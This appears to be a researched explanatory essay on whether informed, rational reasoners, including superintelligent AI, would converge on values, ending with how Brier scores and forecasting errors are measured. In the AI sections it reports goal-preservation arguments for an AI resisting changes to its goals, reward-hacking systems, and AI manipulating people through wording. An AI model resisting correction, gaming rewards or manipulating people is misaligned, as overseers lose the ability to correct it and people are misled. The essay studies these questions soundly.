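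To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which facts and good reasoning led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel says Smith has not supplied any. This objection removes Smith's evidence for convergence, but it isn't evidence that rational people would diverge.

### Parfit's hope

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on moral agreement. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, and that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree about it, as they do in mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011) he made the stronger claim that people who knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences would have similar beliefs about what matters.

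Moral philosophers seem closer to being fully informed and rational than most people, and they still disagree. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, remarks that they seem no nearer to consensus than in Socrates's day, though they agree that pain is bad and that skin colour alone is no reason to harm anyone. Parfit replies that secular ethics has had little time to develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with how religion held back empirical research before the scientific revolution.

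Secular ethics is young, which is a fair reason not to treat present disagreement as final, but also means there is little record to support Parfit's optimism. Sobel points out that this youth also weakens Smith's case. Smith endorses Parfit's remark, but if much past moral agreement relied on religious authority, that agreement is little evidence of what secular reasoners would conclude.

### Coherent eccentrics

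If rationality doesn't require any particular aim, it should be possible to describe a fully rational person with very strange aims. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain and pleasure as most people do, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows the agony will be just as bad as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, and that theories on which reasons come only from a person's desires could not explain why.

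The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper on what she called "ideally coherent eccentrics". Another example is a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. Street holds that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. On her view, if these characters really are coherent and informed, they are not mistaken about their reasons, because no standard outside their own values could make them mistaken.

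Most people find this hard to accept. Street replies that they have not imagined the eccentrics in enough detail. People tend to picture an ordinary man with one odd habit, who would surely regret his choice. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, takes up her point that a man who cared about his pain once Tuesday came would be in conflict with himself, plotting on Monday to make his Tuesday self suffer and regretting it at midnight. A man who was coherent all week would have to be unlike any human being, so intuitions about humans may be a poor guide to him.

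A realist can answer that agony is bad for anyone who feels it, however alien their psychology. That may be right, but it is a claim about what is worth avoiding, and the eccentric would reject it without contradicting himself or getting any ordinary fact wrong. So if Street's characters are possible, information and consistency are not enough to make everyone's values converge. They may still be enough for human beings, who have much of their psychology in common, but that is partly an empirical question.

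### Ignorance and self-interest

Many realists think that human moral disagreement comes largely from mistakes about ordinary facts. The philosopher Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement about the moral issues that arise in everyday life. David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau made similar but more cautious claims. Ralph Wedgwood uses Aristotle's defence of slavery as an example. Aristotle falsely believed that non-Greeks were so inferior mentally that it was in their interest to be slaves. If that belief produced his moral view, he may have had the same basic values as modern readers.

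Smyth argues that such explanations almost always fail for the moral beliefs that people care about most. Some of the supposedly factual beliefs are really moral ones. Racists have often said that the people they hated were not human, which looks like a mistake in biology but can be a moral judgment. The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable, for example, doubted that a Jew could be human because Jews denied that Jesus was the son of God. He was right that they denied it. He was also addressing them in argument, so he can hardly have thought that they lacked human understanding. He used "human" as a mark of moral standing, so learning more biology would not have changed his mind.

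Smyth also argues that people often make up factual reasons for moral views they already hold. For example, a man might say that we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If he learned that they don't, he would probably still want to exterminate them, because his motive is disgust. Smyth relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgements and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards.

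As an illustration, Smyth supposes that intuition drives 75% of moral beliefs and factual beliefs drive the other 25%. If two people disagree, the chance that intuition drives both of their beliefs is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that factual beliefs drive both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Correcting the facts might or might not help in the remaining 38% of disputes.

Smyth makes clear that the 75% is an assumption. The multiplication also treats the two people's beliefs as independent, which they may well not be, since some subjects arouse strong feelings in nearly everyone and others in hardly anyone. At the extreme, if both sides of a dispute always formed their beliefs in the same way, factual beliefs would drive both sides in 25% of disputes. The arithmetic therefore illustrates how Haidt's theory would limit the power of facts to resolve disputes, but it doesn't estimate how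 many disputes facts could end.

Smyth does not draw this conclusion, but his argument also implies that if people have little insight into why they hold their moral views, what they say about themselves is weak evidence. People may be wrong when they say that they oppose a policy because of its effects, or that no facts could change their minds.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008), a moral realist, agrees that correcting people's factual errors would not be enough to resolve moral disagreement. He finds it overwhelmingly unlikely that a Nazi would come to believe in human rights after some lessons on the physiology of pain and the psychology of humiliation. He puts more weight on self-interest as an explanation for disagreement. For example, the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give away most of what they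 have to relieve famine. If they are right, self-interest easily explains why few people believe them, since those who did would have to give up their comforts or think very badly of themselves.

Self-interest would also explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake. Enoch points out that disagreement also grows in other fields, such as economics, when interests are involved. Moral views tend to suit the people who hold them. For example, slavery had more support in the American South, which depended on it more, than in the North.

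Smyth replies that this explanation can also undermine the realist's own moral beliefs, since self-interest and upbringing would distort those too if they distort everyone's. Realists who are confident that slavery is wrong must explain why their views are more reliable than those of the many societies that accepted it. Enoch thinks that general doubt about moral beliefs follows only if the distortion is very strong. But measuring its strength would require knowing how far people's beliefs are from the moral truth, which is what people disagree about.

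Some realists argue that most people have not reflected enough. They recommend a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Simon Fitzpatrick suggests that many disputes might end if people did this. Smyth answers that hardly anyone, including people who believe in human equality, has formed their moral views this way. He thinks the method might produce agreement, but that there is currently no good evidence that it would.

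### The Hopi and the culture of honour

To show that a real disagreement is fundamental, researchers have to rule out ignorance, bias and faulty reasoning on both sides. Brandt tried to do this among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, long before he proposed his test for desires. He lived with them and published a study of their ethics in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that they soon died. Adults told him that nobody objected. Most white Americans of the time would have disapproved.

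Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain why the Hopi and white Americans disagreed about the suffering of animals. The Hopi might have thought that birds feel no pain, for example, or that animals are rewarded after death for what they suffer. He found no such belief, and concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes.

Brandt's failure to find a relevant belief doesn't show that there was none. People may hold a belief without being able to state it, or an outsider may ask the wrong questions. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has criticised Brandt's study, and doubts more generally that anthropologists have documented fundamental moral disagreement. Even if the two groups had the same factual beliefs, they may not have thought about them equally vividly. Brandt's later test requires vivid exposure to the facts, and neither group had gone through anything like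 it.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed a more recent case in 2008. They drew on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who found that white people in the American South were more accepting than northerners of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment, employers around the country received letters from a fictitious job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted in public of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Southern and western employers sent warmer and more understanding replies than northern ones. The regions did not differ in this way when the applicant had instead stolen cars.

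Nisbett and Cohen traced the difference to a "culture of honour". Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders in places such as Scotland. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so a reputation for violent revenge was useful protection. Doris and Plakias argued that northerners and southerners today probably don't differ over any fact that would explain their attitudes, so the disagreement might well persist even if both groups were fully informed and rational.

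The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they put this argument forward tentatively. Critics reply that the two groups may not have examined their attitudes for consistency, and that the difference might disappear if they did. The groups may also disagree about facts. If southerners are more likely to think that a man who ignores an insult invites worse, the two groups may differ over what deters aggression.

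The historical explanation is disputed. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to the idea that honour norms arose to deter attacks, and proposes another theory. The employers' letters would still be evidence of their attitudes if Nisbett and Cohen were wrong about herding. But the cause of an attitude matters because it helps to show what, if anything, would change it. Nobody has put Hopi elders or southern employers through a process like Brandt's and compared the results, so these cases are still only good candidates for fundamental disagreement.

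### What follows if disagreement would persist

Enoch thinks a moral question can have a true answer even if disagreement about it would survive full information and perfect logic, though many philosophers have concluded otherwise. He imagines two careful people who do the same long calculation and get different answers, although neither is tired, drunk or missing any information. An onlooker will conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake, because a sum has only one right answer. A realist can treat a moral dispute in the same way, and take the disagreement itself as evidence that somebody has gone wrong.

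Enoch also questions the usual description of ideal disagreement, in which neither person has false beliefs about non-moral facts. To a realist, a false moral belief is also a mistake about a fact, so it is unfair to ignore false moral beliefs and then say that neither person has made a mistake. A realist can therefore accept that fundamental disagreements exist and hold that one person in each has missed a moral fact.

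This defence works only for people who already have some reason to be realists. Someone who is neutral may see Joan and John differently from Ann and Ben, because people can usually find an arithmetic mistake by checking the working. Enoch concedes that, for a neutral judge, moral disputes between apparently faultless people count somewhat against realism. He also says the most serious challenge to his own kind of realism is explaining how anyone could know moral facts, though he thinks this challenge would arise even if everyone agreed.

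Arguments from disagreement can also undermine themselves. One starts from conciliationism, the view that people should become much less confident when they find that equally able and informed people disagree with them. In ethics, this would require people to suspend judgement about abortion, eating meat and much else. But as Sampson points out, able philosophers disagree about conciliationism too, so by their own standard its supporters should suspend judgement about it. David Christensen, who defends the view, accepts that nobody can now be rationally confident of it, but adds that it may still be true. Sampson's objection therefore stops people from relying on the argument, but it doesn't show which moral beliefs are correct, or that anyone is entitled to be sure of them.

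Relativists hold that two fully informed and rational people who disagree about values may both be right, each relative to a different moral framework. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis defends a different view, which he calls divergentism. It holds that moral claims are true or false independently of anyone's framework, but that people in ideal conditions might still disagree about them. In his example, thoughtful people might never agree about whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and without pain, however much they learned, yet at least one side would be mistaken.

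Davis combines this with the view that moral truth depends partly on human responses and practices, and partly on rules about which moral claims people may assert. On this view, there are no independent moral facts that people could have overlooked. The rules may not settle every question, and people who apply them faultlessly can reach different answers. He compares this to Ronald Dworkin's view that there are right answers about how to interpret a legal text, even though judges may disagree after considering all the evidence.

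He also argues that relativists need divergentism. Two people with the same basic principles can disagree about what those principles imply. A relativist could say that each is right relative to a further framework for interpreting the principles, but people can disagree about what that framework implies too, and so on without end. It is simpler to accept that people can disagree faultlessly within one framework. Relativists who accept this have less need for separate frameworks to explain disagreement.

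It is hard to say what kind of mistake a person has made if they have overlooked nothing and reasoned perfectly. Davis says that it is a mistake only in a special sense. The British philosopher Crispin Wright defended a similar position at length but has since given it up. If Davis is right, there could be a correct number of hours to trade for a life, and Ann and Ben could know every fact about the road, reason without error and still be unable to find out which of them was closer to that number.

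## Arguments about whether far more intelligent reasoners would share values

Ann and Ben might fail to find the correct number of hours only because human minds are too weak for the task. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculated that philosophers have made slow progress on their oldest problems because the human cortex is poorly suited to the work. He compared even the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quotes the passage as a possible reason for hope, since better minds might settle questions that humans have failed to settle.

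If Bostrom is right, long disagreement among human philosophers is weak evidence about what more able reasoners would conclude. But philosophers would also have made slow progress if some of their questions had no answers, so their slow progress doesn't support one explanation over the other.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world should aim to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but his "volition" is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

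Fred and a friend who hands him box B disagree only in belief, but other parts of the proposal change more than beliefs. The AI should also consider what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include the murder. The AI would also have to predict how people would influence one another as they learned, because they do not form their values alone.

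The AI would act only where people's volitions agreed, and would give more weight to strong and settled wishes. A weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. In that case, the AI should not urge people to eat more cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer rather than guess.

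The proposal is therefore a rule for acting on whatever agreement there would be, and gives little reason to expect much agreement. Elsewhere, its author bases his hope for agreement on the psychology that nearly all humans share. He does not extend this hope to every possible mind, and thinks no moral argument would move a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

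In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a machine could have any amount of this skill and use it only to count grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may soon lose its intelligence.

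Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that anyone is likely to build a machine with strange goals. It also leaves open whether strange goals are irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, is irrational, but points out that he could plan superbly and so be highly intelligent. The same could be true of someone unable to grasp moral facts. Much of the thesis's strength comes from defining intelligence narrowly, but the definition still includes the skills that make a good forecaster.

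Even such a capable reasoner might examine its goals and keep the bad ones. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so those goals usually give it a reason to resist changing them. Dung defends the thesis with this argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). In a short summary of the article, Dung compares the agent to a footballer who wants their team to win. Changing that goal would be a bad way to achieve it, because the player might then join the other side.

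Bostrom notes that agents sometimes have reasons to change their goals, such as wanting others to trust them or already wanting to become more compassionate. He adds that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what they are. A person who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, has a reason to revise every other goal. The argument therefore shows how a bad goal could survive any amount of intelligence, but it applies best to agents with definite goals that include no interest in morality, and few people fit that description.

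The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that intelligence and moral sensitivity develop together. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves values, because many of the scientists who left Germany and Austria were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the Nazis had driven them from their posts. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were also enthusiastic Nazis.

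Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, and that an agent who understands morality can have good or bad goals. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might write the best papers in ethics without wanting to follow their recommendations.

Humans seem to change their final goals after reflection, which needs explaining if intelligence and goals are independent. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be only basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. But this would leave out most of what people disagree about, since two people who equally need to eat can still disagree about what a life is worth. The alternative suggestion, that AI systems may differ from humans in this respect, is more plausible, but it leaves open whether more intelligent humans would agree about values.

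### If moral truths could motivate anyone who knew them

Another argument against the thesis comes from metaethics. Suppose that there are moral truths and that a capable enough reasoner could learn them. Suppose also that moral internalism is true, meaning that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then learn what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

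The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström set out this argument in 2018. Its assumptions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But Dung notes that realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who accept both may be much smaller.

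Many internalists make an exception for people who are irrational or psychologically abnormal, or say that other desires can defeat moral motivation. With either qualification, the argument fails. Dung's main reply grants the strongest form of internalism. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice without ever feeling any motivation to follow it. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because by "wrong" she means what other people call wrong. A superintelligence could likewise declare that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the internalist would conclude that the declaration was insincere.

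A realist can answer that such a machine does not really know the moral truth. But it would not need that knowledge for prediction or planning, so its success at those tasks would not show that it had good values.

Dung also finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system to get as much reward as it can. Designers choose what earns the reward, and they can train a system to pursue almost anything, such as the score in a video game. Some systems have learned to circle around collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers wanted. It is an open question whether designers could produce much broader abilities with any reward they liked. If they could not, becoming good at the full range of real tasks might restrict the goals a system could have.

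### Whether agreement would survive more reflection

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether minds that start with roughly human values would come to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse address this by asking whether most people with power would reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, provided that nothing like extinction or an irreversible early mistake got in the way. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would contain most of the possible value, and they think widespread agreement on how to reach one is unlikely.

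People with very different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any aim, so people can agree on them without sharing final values. Some people think well-being consists of pleasure and others think it consists of getting what one wants, but both groups want to cure diseases. If technology let people redesign their lives completely, the first group might choose constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider a poor life. The Forethought essay concedes that people may not run out of improvements they agree on until the world is very different from today's. Present agreement could therefore remain useful for a long time even if it eventually ended.

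Some of today's agreement about values also comes from pressure to conform. Mormon leaders gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people no longer needed one another's approval, such agreement might weaken.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk in which each person's steps are independent. The expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would put them ten times as far apart.

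This model assumes much of what is in dispute. If good arguments move people's values in the same direction, further reflection will bring those values closer together, just as observers with different priors about a coin's bias come to agree as they see more tosses. People who discuss their values also influence one another, so their steps are not independent.

Past moral progress may not show that more intelligent reasoners would come to share values, because people who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has moved towards better ones. Even if the progress is real, its causes may not be enough to complete it. Mistreated groups have often won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

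### Declining to follow a wiser self

Advanced AI could let people reflect far more than they do now, for example by consulting simulations of themselves that had thought for millions of years. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would act on the conclusions. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that after ages of ethical reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they might well buy the present anyway. Others might ask their AI advisers to work only within a religion or ideology they had already chosen, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

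The advisers could explain their reasons, but people might not be able to follow the explanation. The essay compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that they are guessing what most people would do with such advice. Refusing the advice is also different from disagreeing about values. If everyone's wiser self gave the same answer, reflection would have shown that people's values converge, even if nobody acted on them.

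### With and without moral realism

The essay's main argument considers both moral realism and its denial. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. If moral beliefs are inherently motivating, people may avoid learning truths that would require too much sacrifice, as some already avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs are not, people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

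Realism removes any guarantee that the truth is close to what people already want, but it doesn't by itself imply that the truth is strange. The essay also accepts that realism makes agreement in belief more likely. So if realism is true, greater intelligence might well end disputes about what is right without making people more willing to do it.

For the case where realism is false, the essay concentrates on subjectivism. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if the speaker prefers it, and people plainly prefer different things. More sophisticated subjectivists look to what an idealised version of the person would prefer. People might then agree if there were a single correct way to idealise them, but someone who doubts that any values are objectively correct has little reason to think there is one.

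Without a correct procedure, reflection leaves what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor consistency can settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on which experiences count as happiness and how good each one is. People with other views must also decide how to trade one good against another, as Ann and Ben do with hours and lives. The method of reflection raises similar questions, such as how much weight to give intuitions and how much to give simple principles.

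One possible argument for convergence is that everybody prefers experiences that attract them to experiences that repel them, which would give reflection a common target. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that people also value sad films and gruelling exercise. Some readers of a draft of their essay expected that, on reflection, they would want other people to get what they want too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend for ever. The comparison is a fair reason not to be confident that the wish would last, but it isn't evidence that the wish would fade.

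### How much agreement is enough

If moral realism is false, free parameters in people's values make exact agreement unlikely, but people rarely need it. For example, two voters can value a life quite differently and still support the same speed limit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse need much closer agreement because they are asking whether people would create something near the best possible future. They think that a few kinds of experience would probably yield far more value for the same resources than nearly all the others. Two people who favoured slightly different kinds would each think the other was wasting most of the future's potential value. If value is spread more evenly across kinds of experience, each side would lose little from small differences that remain after reflection. They also note that some moral views are easy to satisfy almost completely.

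MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the same demanding standard when they question a common middle position, that humans would converge on reflection but aliens or AI systems would not. They think shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to the same narrow set of values, so if all humans did converge, something else, such as the strength of the arguments, must have led them there and would probably lead other minds there too. The middle position is more plausible under a looser standard, since a shared psychology could make people's values similar without making them identical.

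The essay is more hopeful that a minority will find the correct view and bargain with everyone else. MacAskill now thinks the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in an earlier book.

### Which idealised self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom the essay cites, finds similar gaps within a single person. Each person has many possible idealised selves, and Carlsmith asks what makes one of them the right one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, and has to decide whether their ideal self has read it.

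The order in which an ideal self learns things may affect its views, even if it has full information and so has read everything. Someone who reads an egoist novel first may judge the other books differently from someone who reads it last. A mind that could hold all the facts might also be incomprehensible to the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and cannot explain why to the original.

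Another answer is to use whatever method of reflection the person now favours. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and some would choose a method that left them permanently ignorant. Appealing to the method they would choose if they were wiser is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the method that produced it does not help either, because a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

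A realist can avoid the circle by saying the best method is the one most likely to reach the moral truth, but people would still have to find out which method that is. The problem is worse for people who think idealised attitudes make things good. If one person could reflect without error and end up with any of several sets of values, two people who started out identical could end up disagreeing.

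Carlsmith accepts that different methods of idealisation might still lead to similar values. For example, he doubts that many of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Idealisation could then rule out some values as mistakes while leaving a range of others. Nobody knows how wide that range is, because we can't watch the same person reflect twice from the same starting point.

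### Recent arguments about AI and reflection

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) applies a similar worry to AI. (Carlsmith works for the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Philosophers often try to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, for example when they ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to do this in ethics, only ways that humans would endorse, and different humans might endorse different ones. Carlsmith thinks it more plausible that all rational beings would converge on similar methods in science and mathematics than in ethics.

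On this view, a superintelligence would know how humans would reason about such cases, but making it reason that way itself would be harder. This is much like Dung's point about understanding and motivation. Carlsmith also worries about manipulation. An AI might foresee that a person's answer to a question will depend on how it words the question. It could not find out which wording was fair simply by asking, because the answer to that could depend on wording too. People who reflected with an AI's help might therefore reach values that depended partly on how it chose to present things.

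A more hopeful view appears in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good. A natural abstraction is roughly a concept that very different learners would form because it picks out a real pattern. The AI researcher known as Davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models grasped this concept and no longer merely mirrored human values. Davidad had earlier taken AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without moral ability, but now finds recent models much easier to explain with an older belief that a mind superhuman in every field would also be superhuman at morality.

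However, these models learned from human writing, so one would expect them to pick up human ideas of goodness whether or not those ideas reflect a wider pattern. A system that reached the same ideas without learning anything from humans would be better evidence of a wider pattern.

AI might also change how long reflection takes. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that humanity should think carefully before it spreads through space and transforms it, and that this need not take very long once AI can do the intellectual work. Stefan Torges is more cautious in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026), arguing that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If some values change only as people live through experiences such as raising a child, faster thinking will not be enough to show what those people would come to value.

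Carlsmith points out that people can observe which ethical views they come to share, but not whether those views are right. So nobody will be able to score those views as they can score forecasts, however long people take to reach them.

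## What calibration scores and error analysis measure

Researchers can score a forecast because the event eventually happens or fails to happen. They most often use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. To calculate it, they count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract this from the forecast probability, and square the result. If Ann gives rain a probability of 70%, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Her Brier score is the average over all her questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some studies add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

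### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose Ann believes that the chance of rain is *q* but announces *p*. She should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her announcement affects only the (*p* − *q*)² part, which is zero when she announces what she believes. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

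Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The unsquared gap between forecast and outcome is not proper. Under that rule, Ann would expect a gap of 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

A proper score encourages honesty only in people who want the lowest expected score, and people in a tournament may care more about coming first. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, describe how a forecaster who thinks an event has a 5% chance can announce 0.5% instead. Nineteen times out of twenty, the event doesn't happen and the score is slightly better. If it does happen, the penalty rises from about 0.90 to 0.99. The gamble makes the score worse on average, but a lucky forecaster may win the tournament. The researchers suspect that some top performers took this gamble shortly before questions closed, though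 they can't be sure.

### Two ways to score 0.25

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The method sorts a person's forecasts into groups with the same stated probability and then uses the formula:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution component + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between a stated probability and how often events given that probability happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between that frequency and how often events happened overall, averaged the same way. It is larger when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

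Suppose three people forecast 100 events, of which 50 happen. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The second and third sort the events into the same two groups of 50, and 35 events happen in one group and 15 in the other. The second gives the events in these groups chances of 70% and 30%, which match how often they happen, and the third gives them 90% and 10%.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution component | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
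|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cautious forecaster who always says 50% and the bold one who says 90% or 10% get the same score. The cautious one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones, while the bold one can but is overconfident. Anyone who knows the bold forecaster's record can read "90%" as 70% and "10%" as 30%, and the corrected forecasts will score 0.21. No such correction would improve the cautious forecaster's score, because those forecasts are the same for every event.

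The base-rate term makes it risky to compare scores on different questions. If 10 of 100 events happen, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without being able to tell which events are more likely. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* adjusts scores on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, for the difficulty of each question. Its results also show that a good score may reveal little about how someone made the forecasts. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did well on questions from prediction markets largely by copying the markets' forecasts, which the researchers had included in its prompt.

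### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's formula describes a pattern of errors but not its causes. Satopää and colleagues try to get closer to the causes with their BIN model, which divides error into bias, missing information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

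They illustrate the model with someone who tosses a fair coin twice while others forecast whether both tosses will be heads. With no information, the right forecast is 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of about 0.19. A forecaster who sees the first toss can say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and should expect 0.125. One who sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0% or 60%, and should expect a slightly higher score of 0.13. Another forecaster mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss. This person also says 0% or 50%, but at random, and should expect 0.25, which is worse than the score with no information.

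Researchers need forecasts on many questions to tell bias from noise. They can then estimate how far a group's forecasts are too high or low on average (bias), how closely they follow the outcomes, and how much they vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes (noise). Satopää and colleagues made these estimates using data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability, and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts online. Each year they also picked out the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in their own teams.

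The table gives the model's estimates for forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Each figure is the improvement in Brier score as a share of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
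| Superforecaster teams against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction mattered most in every comparison. This was surprising because the organisers had designed the tutorial to correct biases and set up the teams partly to pool information. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. Superforecaster teams also seem less biased than other teams, but the estimate is uncertain. Their members were also selected for their past accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to ordinary forecasters in such teams.

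Satopää and colleagues suggest that training helped people turn hunches into consistent numbers. For example, a forecast of 95% implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90% implies only 9 to 1. Members of a team could see each other's forecasts, so a wild guess might have hurt their standing. The organisers had also told teams to be wary of groupthink and to take opposing arguments seriously. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and they warn about hindsight.

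They estimate that removing all noise would cut an ordinary group's Brier score by about half, and that removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues also found that simple averaging of people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex ways of combining forecasts also reduce bias and make better use of information.

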